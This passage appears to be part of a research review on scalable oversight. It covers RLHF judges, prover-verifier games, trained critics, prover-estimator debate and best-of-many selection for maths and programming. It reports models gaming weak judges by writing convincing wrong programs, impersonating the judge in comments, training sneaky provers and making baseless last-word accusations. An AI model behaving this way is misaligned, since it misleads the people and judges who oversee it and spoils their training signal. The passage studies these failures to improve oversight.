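| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. The students could not follow them and had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Nobody had told the model to make its programs hard to read, but the scoring did not reward clarity.

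Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may explain much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to 482. So the model being trained usually could not have known the answer, and the model that scored it never saw the story.

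Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model that read the full story and reasoned before answering. Scores and accuracy rose together. When they cut the stories again, accuracy was lower, but it no longer fell during training as scores rose. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the newer model or its reasoning must have mattered too. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the programming result.

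Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common, and that they had withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people without time to read it. A judge that has never seen the story is an extreme case of a judge without the expertise to check an answer. The story results are reasonable evidence of what an expert learns from such a judge, but weak evidence about ordinary training on human ratings. The programming result has held up better.

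*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before scoring trained better models than judges that don't. But with enough training, even a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B could learn patterns that fooled much stronger judges such as GPT-4.1.

### Training a model to be checkable

Scoring a model only on whether its final answers are right can also make its arguments hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school maths problems. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem several ways, and they eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

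The team then added a judge, called the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as that of the model it checked. In each round, the team first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the larger model, called the prover, in two roles. It rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on solutions from both, so its training included the latest misleading ones.

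Over the rounds, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they were about as easy to check as the untrained model's. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. But the method needs problems with known answers, because the trainer has to know which solutions are wrong.

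Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, the verifier still became harder to fool, but people did not become noticeably better at checking the solutions.

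The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The team called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. One possible reason for it is that the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used one model, the solver, to work out the answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained for both jobs was right only 22.3% of the time. The single model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the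 solver's wrong answers, so a judge would still need to catch those.

### Training a critic alongside the solver

If nobody knows the right answers, the judge has to score the argument itself, and a critic arguing against it may help. Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics improved scores in three of the five pairings they tried. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an experiment that trained both a critic and a model that solved competition maths problems. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged the solutions. It voted eight times on each one, and the solver's score was the share of votes in favour. The team used the true answers only to measure the results.

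When the solver trained alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its scores kept rising. It had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critic received whatever share of the votes the solver did not. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed roughly level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference:

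$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because developers without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic found real gaps in solutions, but also quibbled about the wording of the problems. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary that it wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject solutions with catastrophic flaws. In some runs, the team told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for agreeing.

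The critic won almost every debate in early runs that did not limit its visible output, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error.

### Why the critic learned to shout

In July 2026 another team reported similar training on maths problems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The solver and critic were the same mid-sized model, and the judge was a much smaller one. Solutions became more accurate, and the debates produced better solvers with this weak judge than training without a critic did. But the judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solver first and then denounce the solution in its final turn, in harsh language with little substance.

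This is because the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. When a solution is correct, a critic that admits this gets almost no reward, while one that makes a baseless accusation gets 0.2 on average if the accusation persuades the judge 20% of the time. Accusations are more effective when the critic speaks last, because the solver cannot answer them.

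The team suggested penalizing the critic heavily if the solver shows that its criticism is baseless. In the example, if the solver can expose 30% of baseless criticisms, a penalty above 0.67 (0.2/0.3) removes the incentive to make them. But a weak judge would have to decide whether the solver had exposed anything, and a dishonest solver could call a fair criticism baseless. The team also suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, which removes the advantage of the last word but still rewards the critic for every rejection.

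These results are preliminary. They come from one set of training runs with a single random seed, and the solver was already good at the problems. The team also limited how much the models could reason, and Kenton and colleagues think they did this to make the problems hard enough.

A better critic may not make up for a poor judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to say whether solutions were right, using the true answers, and it became accurate. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

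### Training the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, the estimator does best by giving accurate probabilities, and no critic gains from every rejection. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models under this method, mainly using a one-billion-parameter model and questions about long passages. They trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

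The estimator's accuracy was around 60% and did not clearly improve. The prover barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a somewhat larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%. If a prover cannot split a claim sensibly, the judge's verdict on the last subclaim is weak evidence about the original claim, so neither side can learn much from it.

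Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, but do not think it refutes the theory. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the debates were too short to include long obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the theory's incentives are not enough to teach a weak model, but leaves open whether the protocol stops obfuscation once models can play it competently.

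### Choosing the best of many answers

Without training a model, researchers can estimate what a judge would teach it. They sample many answers from a model, keep the one the judge scores highest, and check whether it is more likely to be right than a typical answer. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this on 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions, with 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique.

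Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy on programming problems, because the judge preferred persuasive wrong programs. Adding a critic prevented this. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Choosing the critiques most likely to win did not detectably change accuracy, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. A follow-up comment on the study found that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped much more than choosing the harshest one.

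A winning critique can still be a bad one. In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6, but the correct value is 5. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after one critique mistakenly confirmed the 6, and 0% after another critique wrongly claimed that the value was 4.

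The true value is 5. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, because each two-step attempt succeeds half the time. The second critique was right that the formula was wrong, but its own figure was wrong too. A judge that cannot do the calculation rewards this critique as much as a correct one, and would have done the same if the formula had correctly given 5 and the critique's figure had still been 4.

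### Can a judge that rejects too much train a good solver?

The July experiment suggests that a harsh judge can still teach an expert, since the solutions improved even as the judge rejected more correct ones. Under the update rule, what the expert learns depends on how much higher the judge scores right answers than wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to what it teaches. The harsh judge in the ice cube example gave right answers 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1. If it accepts answers at those rates, only 52.5% of its first verdicts are correct. A judge that approves everything is correct 62.5% of the time, but it teaches nothing because every answer gets the same score.

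A judge can be too harsh to be useful. Suppose it accepts 2% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the model gives eight answers to a question, four of them right. All eight score zero about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power), and the model then learns nothing from that question. A critic that wins almost every debate causes the same problem, which may help explain why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues did not limit their critic's output.

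They tolerate a harsh critic, even one that lies, because they use only the solver's first answer after deployment. But in their experiment a single model learned both roles, and they did not measure whether the critic's habits carried over to the model's other work.

A penalty for opacity is different from general harshness because it falls on only some of the right answers. Because training compares a model's answers with one another, the effect of the penalty depends on what else the model could have said:

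- If every answer to the question is opaque, they all lose the same amount and the penalty teaches nothing.
- If the model can give the same right answer clearly, it learns to do so.
- If its right argument is opaque but it can also give a simple wrong one, like the argument that the water rises, the penalty can teach it to be wrong.

The last case is a reason to keep the penalty small. As in the worked example, the expert gains by giving a fake simple explanation whenever it scores higher on average than an opaque argument would.

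Asking for a tidy format doesn't make an answer checkable either. When Kenton and colleagues told a lone solver to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than it did without that instruction and then fell quickly.

Before training, developers can estimate how large a penalty is safe by sampling the model's simple wrong answers to questions with known answers and averaging the judge's scores for them. If the average is 0.4, scoring opaque answers at 0.54 still favours the opaque right answer, but scoring them at 0.30 favours the simple wrong one. Developers would need to repeat the check during training, because the model may learn to write simple wrong answers that score higher.
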